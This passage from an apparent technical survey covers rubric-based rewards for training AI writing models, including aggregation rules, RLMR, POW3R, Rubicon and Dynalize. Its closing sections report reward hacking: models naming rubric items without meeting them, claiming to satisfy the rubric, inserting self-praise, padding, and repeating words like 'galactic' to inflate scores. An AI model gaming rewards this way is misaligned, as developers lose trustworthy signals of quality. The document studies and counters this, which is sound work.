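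The minimum rule needs neither weights nor floors. P scores 0.30, Q 0.40 and R 0.60, so R wins. However, a text with scores of 0.61 and 0.61 would beat one with 0.99 and 0.60, which seems wrong for almost any purpose. The reward also depends only on the lowest score, so one mistake by the judge can decide it. With twenty criteria, the lowest score will often be a mistake. The minimum therefore works better with two or three scores that the developer trusts.

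Finally, the judge can read all the criteria and give one overall score, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls implicit aggregation. The judge can then make exceptions that nobody wrote into a formula, such as forgiving a 30-word sentence in a eulogy because the grandmother used to say it. In the medical test, a single score for the whole list reached 36.7 on the physicians' criteria, about the same as the full method's 36.8. But nobody can see what weights the judge used, or be sure that it used the same ones for the next text.

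### RLMR: a writing score and a constraint checker

Most of these rules have had little testing on creative writing. Tencent's *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for Reinforcement Learning with Mixed Rewards, is an exception. It combines a reward model for writing quality with a checker for constraints such as word limits and required phrases.

The writing model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on 200,000 human comparisons. The checker is Qwen2.5-72B, which lists the constraints in a request and checks each one. A text passes only if it meets them all. The researchers chose this rule because they consider a text that meets only some constraints no more usable than one that meets none.

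It is hard to choose a fixed weight for these two signals, because the writing score varies continuously and the checker only says pass or fail. RLMR instead calculates a penalty for each group, just large enough to push every text that breaks a constraint below the group's average. Suppose the group has n texts with rewards r_i, and k of them break a constraint. The best of those k has a reward of r_max. After subtracting a penalty δ from each of the k texts, the group's mean is (sum of r_i − k·δ) / n. The researchers want even the best offender to end up at least γ below that mean:

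r_max − δ ≤ (sum of r_i − k·δ) / n − γ.

Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (n·r_max + n·γ − sum of r_i) / (n − k).

In the paper's example, three texts have rewards that add up to 19, and the one with a reward of 8 breaks a constraint. With γ = 1, its penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. Suppose that text is a beautiful eulogy that takes six minutes to read aloud, and the two eulogies that keep to the time limit score 7 and 4. Before the penalty, the mean reward is 6.33 and the long eulogy has the highest advantage, +1.67. The penalty lowers its reward to 4 and the mean to 5, so its advantage falls to −1. The eulogy that scored 7 now has an advantage of +2, and the one that scored 4 has −1.

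The penalty grows as more texts break constraints, since n − k shrinks. If all the texts in a group break constraints, no penalty can push them all below the group's average. The software drops such groups, along with groups in which every reward is very high or very low, and samples new prompts.

Liao and colleagues compared RLMR with training on each signal alone and with a fixed average that gives the two signals equal weight. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5:

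| Reward | WritingBench (out of 10) | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Checker only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Fixed average | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR, without dropping groups | 7.34 | 9.3% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

ComplexBench, like IFEval, tests instruction following. WriteEval is Tencent's own set of 890 Chinese writing requests. Its percentages are low because they measure how often Claude 4 Opus preferred the model's text to a reference that human experts had picked from six stronger models' answers.

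Training on either signal alone improved one ability but worsened the other. The model trained only on the writing score also wrote much longer texts, averaging over 1,400 tokens. RLMR was the only reward in the table that improved all four results. It beat the fixed average by 0.80 on WritingBench, but by only 0.21 without the step that drops groups. The penalty itself seems to improve instruction following more than quality. The researchers tried only one fixed weighting, and another might have done better.

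RLMR also beat the fixed average on three other models, except for a small loss on ComplexBench with one of them. Human evaluators compared texts for 200 WriteEval requests, with ties allowed. They preferred RLMR to the writing score alone in 45.5% of cases and to the fixed average in 33.5%. The abstract of the AAAI version, published in March 2026, gives a win rate of 72.75% in expert comparisons. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the higher one excludes ties, so the size of the human preference is uncertain.

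In one published example, a doctor wanted a reply to a patient's thank-you letter, with prescribed opening and closing sentences. The model trained on the writing score wrote a warm letter but left out the required opening. The model trained on the fixed average included both sentences, but its letter read like a template. RLMR's letter included both and still sounded sincere.

RLMR enforces the constraints in a brief, but it still rates the writing with a single score. It doesn't give the model that produces this score any criteria based on the purpose of the piece, such as that a eulogy should comfort people.

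### POW3R: more weight on what the model can learn

A weight can express how much a criterion matters in the finished text or how much it should influence training. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues argue in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (2026) that these should be separate numbers. If all six eulogies in a group end with comfort, or none do, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO cancels that amount when it subtracts the group's mean reward. The model then learns nothing about the criterion from that group, however important the criterion is.

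The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, used 1,300 prompts to measure how often a model's attempts all meet or all miss a criterion. Untrained models met 17–26% of the criteria in every attempt and 20–33% in none. Together, these criteria held 45–51% of the weight within their categories. The weights people assigned to criteria were almost unrelated to how much the results varied between attempts.

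Their method, POW3R, keeps the human weights for evaluation but multiplies each one by a factor during training. The factor starts at 1, and the software updates it after each pass through the data:

1. It calculates the share p of attempts that meet the criterion, and from it the spread g = √(p(1 − p) + 0.0001).
2. It divides g by the weighted average spread in the criterion's category, which gives a ratio ρ.
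3. It calculates a target of 0.5 + 0.5ρ and limits it to between 0.67 and 1.5.
4. The new factor is 0.8 × the old factor + 0.2 × the target.

Suppose two eulogy criteria in one category both have weight 3. Half the attempts say who the grandmother was to the people in the room, and all of them keep to the facts. The spreads are 0.50 and 0.01, so the targets are 1.48 and 0.67. After one update the factors are 1.10 and 0.93, and the first criterion has 54% of the training weight instead of 50%. If the pattern continued, its share would approach 69%. The lower limit keeps some weight on truthfulness, so the model still loses reward if it starts inventing things.

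Tyagi and colleagues tested POW3R on questions about images and on health advice, using three models for each. POW3R had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons. For one model, it reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. For Qwen3-4B, training raised the health score from 28.0 to 29.6 with the static weighted sum and to 32.7 with POW3R.

The tests did not include fiction, and the criteria for writing style gained the least because the models already met most of them. A particular risk in fiction is that a judge may mark a vague criterion, such as "honours her memory", almost at random. About half the attempts will then pass, which gives the criterion the largest possible spread, and POW3R will increase its weight. A developer should therefore check that repeated judgments agree before using the spread to set the weights.

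*Focal Reward* (2026) also changes the weights during training, but it favours criteria that the model's texts rarely meet. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the weighted sum altogether. They treat a rubric like a school test, in which each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. A response of quality z meets the criterion with probability

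P(met) = Φ(a × (z − b)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts, given a mild assumption that extreme values are rare. Across four sets of mostly medical and scientific questions, this raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 points over the weighted sum. It assumes, however, that every criterion measures one shared quality. That is doubtful for stories like P and Q, where speakability and originality pull in opposite directions.

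### Who sets the weights

In most projects, whoever writes the rubric also sets the weights. If a language model writes it, the weights may be little more than guesses. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which concerns programming agents, warns that weights set by a model can overemphasise secondary behaviour. Its method instead searches for the weights that rank the most pairs of past attempts correctly, even after small changes to the scores.

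For writing, the "right order" has to come from readers who know the brief. The Bradley-Terry model can estimate the weights from their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(sum of w_k × (s_k(A) − s_k(B))).

With only four criteria, a few hundred comparisons under one brief should give a rough estimate of their weights. If readers who want a eulogy consistently choose truthful texts over vivid ones, truthfulness will get a large weight even if nobody asked for it.

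*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared equal weights, a benchmark's official weights and weights learned by a small network by counting how often each put a whole group of responses in the correct order. The learned weights beat equal weights in nine of ten settings, while the official weights did so in four. But the paper defined the correct order by how many criteria each response met, with every criterion counting the same. That favours equal weights, so the result is no reason to ignore a family that says truthfulness matters most.

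Users should arguably set the few weights that matter. Most people couldn't say whether comfort deserves a weight of 0.2 or 0.3, but they can easily say "above all, it has to be true", and the developer can turn that into a minimum score for truthfulness.

### Overlapping criteria and mismatched scales

Overlapping criteria can make the effective weights differ from the assigned ones. If "warm tone", "heartfelt mood" and "tender language" each have weight 2 and truthfulness has weight 3, warmth accounts for two thirds of the reward. Removing duplicates when drafting the rubric helps, but scores on criteria with different names can still be correlated.

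One remedy is to average within categories first:

reward = average over the categories of (weighted average of the scores in that category).

The three warmth criteria then count together as one category, and adding more of them would not increase their influence. Tyagi and colleagues used this rule as a baseline, and all six models got a higher main rubric score with it than with the plain weighted sum. On health advice, it raised Gemma 3's score from 25.4 to 27.1, and POW3R added only one more point. A developer who wants a simple improvement could start with this rule.

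ArmoRM has a correction for overlap with length. Most of its ratings rose with verbosity, so even a good gate would have rewarded long answers. The researchers therefore adjusted each rating:

adjusted rating = rating − λ × verbosity rating,

with λ chosen so that the adjusted rating had no correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset. This works only as well as the dataset matches the task. In general chat, extra length may be mostly padding, but in a long story it may be where the characters develop.

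Scores on different scales cause a similar problem. *reward-lens* (2026) found that typical differences between a preferred and a rejected response were 4 to 10 units for one reward model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. If a developer added the two scores, ArmoRM would have almost no influence on the total. Default values can also distort the reward. When a scoring call fails, the software in *Writer-R1* gives the text 0.4. In a group that averages 0.7, the text would be treated as much worse than the others because of a technical fault. Leaving it out of the group would be safer.

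Even one judge can use different scales for different criteria. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. The criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain. Suppose a judge's truthfulness score averages about 0.9 for truthful eulogies and 0.2 for untruthful ones, while its comfort score averages 0.6 for eulogies that comfort the family and 0.5 for those that don't. At equal weights, truthfulness has seven times as much influence as comfort.

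Rescaling the scores so that every gain is the same made the results worse in Fan and colleagues' tests. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. When the gain on a criterion is small, the judge can barely tell good from bad on that criterion, and stretching the scores magnifies its errors.

They had more success with clipping. For each group, the software sorts the scores into a low cluster and a high cluster and finds the median of each. It then replaces any score outside these medians with the nearer median. If the medians are −3 and 4, a score of 15 counts as 4, so a single very confident verdict can't outweigh several modest ones. Clipping raised the share of correctly ordered groups to 77.2%.

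The effect on training was larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, using a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B. Mistral-7B's WritingBench score, on a scale from 10 to 100, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores and to 52.2 with clipped ones, averaged over three runs. Mistral-7B is an old model and a weak writer, so a better model would probably gain less. But clipping is easy to try because it needs no extra judge calls or labels.

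## Training a writer model on the reward

Once the criterion scores add up to one number, GRPO can use it to train the writer model. Most of the important decisions come before the first update: which briefs to train on, which standard to apply to each, and how much of that standard to show the model.

### Choosing prompts and briefs

Researchers often work backwards from finished stories to write prompts. Rajendhran and colleagues had a language model write a prompt for each of 1,388 human stories. For *Rubric Curriculum RL*, the untrained writer model did this itself and produced only 200 prompts. A prompt made this way describes a plot but doesn't necessarily specify who will read the story or why, so the developer may have to add that.

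The briefs should cover the genres that users want. Rajendhran and colleagues trained their model only on short stories. On WritingBench, it did best on tasks close to storytelling, such as fan fiction and podcast scripts, and was weaker on biography and book reviews. Eulogies have a lot in common with biographies, so training on stories alone might not improve them much.

Prompts of medium difficulty are the most useful for training. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested the base model on each candidate prompt before training and kept only the prompts with scores in the middle of the range. Prompts with very high scores leave the model little to learn, and those with very low scores are often faulty. When training covers several kinds of brief, filtering each kind separately seems safer. If the model already writes good bedtime stories and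 poor magazine stories, a single score range for all briefs could remove most prompts of both kinds and leave mostly others, such as eulogies.

### Fixing the standard

All the texts in a group need the same rubric or condition, because each text's advantage depends on how the others scored. If the judge marked three eulogies for comfort and three for originality, score differences between the two sets would mean very little.

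The rubric can still change between rounds of training. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model reviews the writer model's attempts and decides whether the rubric needs a "patch", which fixes an error or a loophole, or an "upgrade", which raises the standard. After either change, new rewards can't be compared with old ones, so the developer should keep some earlier texts and score them again with the new rubric.

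*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt for writing a story rubric that helps a weak grader agree with an expert on the advantage, not on the absolute score. A judge can score every eulogy ten points too high without doing harm, but swapping the best eulogy with the third best is harmful.

### What the writer model sees

If the reward depends on the brief, the writer model has to see the brief. Suppose it sees only the request, while half the groups are scored with the eulogy rubric and half with the magazine rubric. The plain text might get an advantage of +0.3 under the eulogy rubric and −0.3 under the magazine rubric. The updates would roughly cancel, and the model would drift towards texts that score tolerably well under both.

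It is less clear whether the writer model should also see the criteria. *Writer-R1* shows the model its rubric. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* does the opposite with scientific and technical questions, where the judge uses source material that the model being trained never sees.

A model trained with the rubric in its prompt will probably need a rubric when it is used, too. It may also learn to follow rubrics too literally. If the rubric says the ending should name something the listeners still have, the model can add a sentence about the jars of honey she left behind to any eulogy. A model that is given only "I'll read this at her funeral on Thursday" has to infer what the listeners need. Training on the brief alone is closer to real use, because people rarely write rubrics.

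So a reasonable default is to show the model the brief and hide the rubric. This is fair only if the model could infer each criterion from the brief. The model couldn't guess that the family wants no mention of her last illness, so the brief should state it.

### Sampling, scoring and updating

In published work, groups usually contain six to sixteen texts. A larger group is more likely to include an unusually good attempt, but it takes more work to score, especially with pairwise comparisons. Eight texts make 28 pairs, so a judge that compares each pair on 13 criteria, one at a time, makes 364 comparisons per prompt. *Rubric Curriculum RL* suggests a Swiss-system tournament, as in chess, to reduce the number of comparisons.

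The developer also has to decide whether to keep the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, because it can cancel the benefit of training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a 4-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty beat its untrained version in 73.9% of comparisons on FictionBench, a test of short stories. When trained with the penalty, it won 50.5%, about what it would get against an identical model. Dropping the penalty also removes a safeguard, so outside checks matter more.

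### Stopping by an outside measure

The reward is a poor guide to when to stop training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* trained each model with a single criterion as its reward, such as plot coherence or character development. The score on that criterion kept rising for all 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

A better method is to save a copy of the model every 50 or 100 steps and have it write texts for briefs it hasn't trained on. A judge from another model family, with different instructions, compares these texts with the original model's. The developer stops training when the win rate has not risen for several checks and keeps the copy with the highest win rate.

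The final test then needs fresh briefs. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model to follow complex instructions and chose the best version by its score on 81 held-out prompts. The average score on those prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Some of that rise may be luck, because choosing the best of several versions favours one that happened to do well on those prompts. The answers also became 33% shorter, so the gain didn't come from padding.

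### Rubrics as Rewards

Reports of successful training often compare the trained model with the model it started from. An improvement can come from the conditioned reward, but also from extra training data, longer texts, or using the same judge for training and testing. The experiments differ a lot in how well they separate these causes.

*Rubrics as Rewards* has the cleanest comparison, though in medicine and science rather than fiction. Researchers at Scale AI collected about 20,000 prompts in each field. For each prompt, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis needs in the first four hours, one essential criterion is that the answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents. The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5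 with GRPO on groups of 16 answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Implicit aggregation, in which the judge weighs the criteria itself, gave better results than adding them up by formula. On HealthBench-1k, a subset of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, Scale AI reports a score of 0.3194 for this method and 0.2489 for training on a plain rating without a rubric. A later version of the paper gives results for a model trained on other HealthBench conversations:

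| Reward in training | Score on HealthBench-1k |
|---|---|
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Every row starts from the same model, so a better base model can't explain the differences. The rubric alone added 8.1 points to the plain rating, and a reference answer alone added 7.8. A eulogy has no reference answer, so the 32.0% figure is more relevant.

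Some of those 8.1 points may come from how the test was scored. GPT-4o-mini judged answers in both training and evaluation, and HealthBench also scores answers by rubrics. Answers can score higher there by covering more material, so length may have helped too. But the method also improved accuracy on multiple-choice science questions by up to a relative 7% over the plain rating, and the choice of judge has little influence on those scores.

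A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. This supports conditioning the reward on the request, at least where success depends on specific facts. Weighting the criteria by importance mattered much less. Without the importance labels, the score in one test went from 37.2% to 38.8%.

### Rubicon

Huang and colleagues, at Ant Group and Zhejiang University, tried rubrics on a much wider range of tasks, including creative writing. They built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics, some for a single prompt and others for a whole type of task. People wrote some, language models wrote others, and the two wrote the rest together. They trained their model, Rubicon-preview, on just over 5,000 examples.

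| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Rubicon-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing V3 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| WritingBench | 75.7 | 80.1 |
| Judging writing (Judgemark V2) | 56.2 | 69.2 |
| Average of seven open-ended tests | 65.3 | 70.5 |
| Average of five reasoning tests | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| Average of six general tests | 78.2 | 78.9 |

The average gain of 5.2 points includes a large gain on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing, not how well it writes. The average gain on the other six tests is 3.9 points. The reasoning average includes a gain of 4.2 points on one mathematics contest and losses of 4.3 points on programming and 2.7 on difficult science questions.

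Both columns start from the same model, but the table has no version trained on the same examples with a plain rating instead of rubrics. It therefore shows the effect of the whole training recipe, but not how much of that effect came from the rubrics. Huang and colleagues found that adding more rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains.

Their most useful result for a developer is about the order of training. A model trained only on creativity and empathy lost about 6 points on each of two instruction-following tests, and one trained only on instructions lost 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. They therefore trained on constraints first and creative tasks second. The resulting model lost only 1.9 points on one of the instruction tests and gained 4.5 on the other. RLMR addresses the same conflict between creative and instruction training in a single run.

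Rubicon also shows that training on a rubric can change a model's style, though not always as intended. One rubric calls for plain narrative with short sentences, restrained emotion and no "AI-speak". When a user asked the base model when it had felt most alive, it answered that it had no such experiences. The trained model told a story about a solo trek in the Swiss Alps in which "my body was a symphony of ache". This sounds less like a typical chatbot answer, but the prose is ornate and the story is invented. The rubric rewards concrete personal detail and has no criterion for truth. A model with the same habit might invent a childhood memory in a eulogy.

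### A storytelling reward that gives reasons

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba, January 2026) applies a generative reward model to fiction. The researchers collected over 4,000 pairs of story passages, and professional screenwriters chose the better one in each. The model's input includes the characters, the plot so far and an outline of the next scene. It writes an assessment of how well the two passages work, then picks one.

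The screenwriters gave verdicts without reasons, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate explanations. They kept an explanation only if it reached the screenwriter's verdict whichever passage came first, which left about 1,400 examples. They first trained the reward model to imitate these examples. They then trained it on the remaining pairs, and on new pairs about which several strong models agreed, rewarding it for each correct choice.

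On 500 new pairs, the largest version agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a single-score reward model of the same size, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. When training the writer model, the software picks one text in each group at random as a reference. Each of the other texts gets +1 if the reward model prefers it to the reference and −1 if it doesn't.

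People then compared the trained writer model with several others on 300 new prompts:

| Compared with | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single score | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The win over Gemini is weak evidence that the reward helped, because the writer model had 72 billion parameters and, before this training began, had trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, followed by some 5,000 examples from published novels. The comparison in the second row is closer to a fair test, but the two models also differed in how training weighted each example. When Li and colleagues changed only the reward model, readers preferred the version with the generative reward 62.7% of the time.

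This is probably the best evidence so far that a richer reward improves fiction, because the base model was the same and people judged the results. Win rates alone can't show whether readers were partly choosing longer passages. The experiment also compares a reward model that reasons about two texts with one that scores a single text. It doesn't test the reward model without the outline and characters, so we can't tell how much the brief contributed.

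### Adding one criterion at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* needs no human preferences and no stronger judge. A frozen copy of the untrained writer model does the judging. This can work because recognising the better of two stories is easier than writing one, and the paper gives a formula for the benefit. If the judge chooses between two texts by the same model, the expected gain in quality over taking one at random is

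gain = average of |difference in quality| × (probability that the judge picks the better text − 1/2).

Suppose two attempts at the eulogy differ in quality by 0.2 on average, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, however large the difference. The gain over choosing at random is (0.7 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.04. The gain is zero if all the attempts are equally good or the judge is guessing, and negative if the judge prefers the worse text. The paper proves that a small idealised training update improves quality in proportion to this gain.

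A story's reward on each criterion is the share of the other stories in its group that it beats. Training starts with one criterion, whether the story fits the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. For example, at step 400, "Show, Don't Tell" becomes the fifth criterion, with a weight of 0.5, and the other four have 0.125 each. A story that beats six of its seven rivals on the new criterion and three of seven on each of the others gets a total reward of 0.5 × 6/7 + 0.5 × 3/7 = 0.64.

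Three people each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model to the original 70.5% of the time. They didn't significantly favour longer stories. On another writing benchmark, with judges that weren't used in training, the trained model won 69.3% of comparisons under GPT-5.2, 65.4% under DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% under Claude Opus 4.5. But when Claude scored the stories one at a time instead of in pairs, the trained model scored slightly lower than the original, at 40.0 against 40.8.

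So most of the 70.5% seems to be a real improvement on the base model. The human readers didn't compare the method with other rewards, but GPT-5.2 did:

| Reward in training | Win rate against the base model (FictionBench) | Score on stories with required elements |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 criteria at once, absolute scores | 57.5% | 80.3 |
| Criteria added gradually, absolute scores | 55.7% | 79.6 |
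| All 13 criteria at once, pairwise | 69.6% | 82.0 |
| Criteria added gradually, pairwise | 73.9% | 80.9 |

Comparing texts in pairs accounts for most of the gain. Adding the criteria gradually brought another 4.3 points on FictionBench with pairwise comparisons, but none with absolute scores. On the second benchmark, where the base model scores 77.0 before training, the pairwise reward did better without the gradual schedule. The schedule may help mainly by letting training continue for longer. The win rate was still rising after 1,000 steps, while it levelled off early in training on the fixed rubric with absolute scores.

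The order of the criteria hardly seems to matter. The researchers had put the basics first and originality last, but three random orders did as well or better, with win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%.

This method doesn't write a separate rubric for each purpose, and one of its results weakens the case for doing so. On medical conversations, 13 general criteria, added gradually, raised the score by 14.6%, compared with 13.5% for rubrics specific to each conversation. On the conversations with the most reliable criteria, the gains were 25.4% and 10.5% respectively. But some of the general criteria depend on the request, such as whether the answer suits the user's apparent expertise. A fixed criterion like "suits the stated audience" can likewise give different scores under different briefs, if the judge reads the brief.

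A developer could use the method for eulogies by adding the criteria from the eulogy rubric one at a time. Truthfulness should stay outside the schedule, as a condition that every text must meet. If it were the first of 13 criteria, its weight would fall from 1 to 1/24 by the time the last one was added.

### What the laboratories disclose

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a simple form of self-judging, in which the model judged answers to open-ended questions and voting was used to make its verdicts more reliable. On RewardBench, taking the majority of six votes raised the model's accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%. But voting can't supply a purpose that the prompt leaves out.

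*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares finished models on Chinese writing, genre by genre. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76% of comparisons on technical texts, 66% on reports and 53% on news stories. These figures can help a user choose a model for reports, but they don't isolate the effect of any reward, because the two models differ in almost everything else.

NVIDIA's reward for Nemotron-Cascade 2 measures general helpfulness. The fullest accounts from large companies of conditioned rewards for writing describe research projects such as Rubicon, Alibaba's storytelling model and Tencent's RLMR. The companies may not use the same recipes for their commercial chatbots.

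## Catching reward hacking and sameness

A rising reward can mean better writing or reward hacking. The training curve looks the same in both cases, so the developer has to look for other signs, which depend on the kind of reward. A model can also write good texts that are nearly all alike, and a reward that scores each text on its own can't detect this sameness.

### How each kind of reward fails

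A single score comes to reward surface features that happened to accompany readers' choices. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared two writer models with the same base, one trained on a single score and the other on a generative reward model. The first model's texts were 45% longer on average and contained seven times as much explanation or praise of the text itself. In a eulogy, such commentary might be a closing paragraph about why the honey jars are a moving image.

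With a rubric, the writer model can earn reward by naming the criteria without meeting them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested for this before any training by editing answers to medical questions. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A eulogy could likewise score higher by mentioning the honey, the doorsteps and the neighbours in one sentence and saying nothing more about them.

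A weak judge makes this worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined criteria that a model had just learned to satisfy, according to its training judge. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge in medical training, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these passing verdicts early on and 65% by the end. With a stronger training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The wrong verdicts were of three kinds, each about a third of the total: the judge accepted part of a compound criterion, assumed something the answer never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. For example, a judge might pass an answer on "names the honey and says who received it" when the answer only names the honey.

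A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out important faults. In the same research, Shan and Shao report that judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Criteria met by including something made up 90.2% of the rubric's weight, and a longer answer meets more of them. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) found a similar imbalance. After ordinary rubric training, the share of "presence" criteria that answers met rose by 15.0 points, while the share of "absence" criteria they met, such as avoiding an error, fell by 3.2. When training also included a reward for precision, which depends on how much of the answer is necessary, the "absence" share rose by 5.7 points instead.

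Writing seems less prone to this problem than medicine. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming an item raised the writing reward by only 1.3 points, which could be chance. Judges that never saw the rubric also preferred the rubric-trained writer model in nearly every clear comparison. The paper does not establish why, but suggests that writer models may work new material into a text instead of tacking it on. Adding relevant but unrequested material still raised the writing reward by 18.9 points, so a rubric may well favour a eulogy that is too long.

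The judge has biases of its own, whatever the criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Length, flattery or a text's claims about its own quality can bias a judge's score, and training can raise the score through this bias as easily as through quality. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found responses that claimed to meet the rubric, which the judge could score highly. At one point in training, all eight responses got full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric score couldn't rank the responses in those groups.

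In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) took two families of small open models and used the version from each stage of training to judge pairs of stories. Training made the judges more sensitive to length and to the order in which the stories were presented. When asked which story was "more creative", trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, and one picked the scrambled version 87% of the time. Every judge passed the same test when asked which story was "better".

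### Dynalize

In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues showed in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that a single score can fail badly on fiction, and they tested a remedy called Dynalize. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps to write short stories, using the LitBench reward model, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, to provide the reward. As an outside measure, they used EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, in which a language model scores 96 stories on 22 criteria.

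When training used only the reward model, the reward kept rising while the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model's reasoning also changed, although the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned the Reddit forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

Dynalize keeps the reward model and adds penalties while training continues:

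1. Every five steps, the software samples 32 recent stories, two for each of 16 prompts, and marks the ones that training is reinforcing.
2. A large language model, GLM 5.2, looks for faults in the reinforced stories and describes them as penalties. It needs examples from at least two prompts.
3. The software discards duplicates and adds at most one new penalty to the active list.
4. A smaller model checks every new story against the whole list in one call.
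5. The software removes a penalty when none of the sampled stories triggers it any more.

The reward is then

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties triggered.

Suppose a story scores 12.2 but triggers three penalties, which lower its reward to 10.7. A story that scores 11.0 and triggers none gets a higher reward.

The run produced 15 penalties for fiction. One, "Overblown cosmic-scale power creep", covers stories that inflate the stakes far beyond the prompt, such as one where a sheep saves a continent from destruction. Another, "Sentimental epilogue over-extension", covers stories that continue for several paragraphs after the ending, repeat the theme and finish on a poetic line.

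| Reward in training | Peak benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Reward model's score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The benchmark uses a model as its judge, here GLM 5.2. The same model had written the penalties, so it may have favoured stories without the faults it had listed. In a parallel experiment on counselling, two other judges agreed that Dynalize did better, but Baldo and colleagues didn't repeat that check for fiction or ask people to compare the stories. The spread of "galactic" is firmer evidence of hacking, because counting a word doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

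An obvious alternative is to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling by adding about 15,000 comparisons that targeted the faults they had found. The benchmark score still fell during training, and the new faults were mostly different from the old ones.

This suggests using a learned score for merits and written criteria for faults. Spangher and colleagues found that much of what crowds like in stories is hard to write down. Faults are easier to describe, at least after they have recurred across many stories. However, Baldo and colleagues didn't train a model on a rubric alone, so their results don't show that a learned score is the better starting point.

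The model that writes the penalties should also see the brief, and each genre should have its own list of penalties. One of the 15 marks a story down for repeating a line from the prompt as a refrain. That penalty would be wrong for many bedtime stories and for a eulogy built around something the grandmother used to say.

### Closing loopholes in a rubric

Dynalize can find a fault only after the writer model has started to produce it. With a rubric, the developer can look for loopholes before training. In May 2026, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, described a test that uses three language models. The first reads a criterion and writes a response that should score well while defeating the criterion's purpose. The second scores the response from 0 to 10. The third, which doesn't see the score, decides whether the response really is an exploit. The result is

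fool rate = exploits that score 7 or more / all attempts.

Another model then uses the failures to edit the criterion. It can cap the score, name something the judge shouldn't reward, limit when the criterion applies, or split the criterion in two. The software accepts an edit only if it lowers the fool rate without making judges agree less on a set of test cases.

A model could exploit the criterion "Ends with comfort" by closing with "And so, dear friends, be comforted." To fix this, the rubric could cap the score at 0.5 if the last lines tell the listeners how to feel without giving them a reason to feel it.

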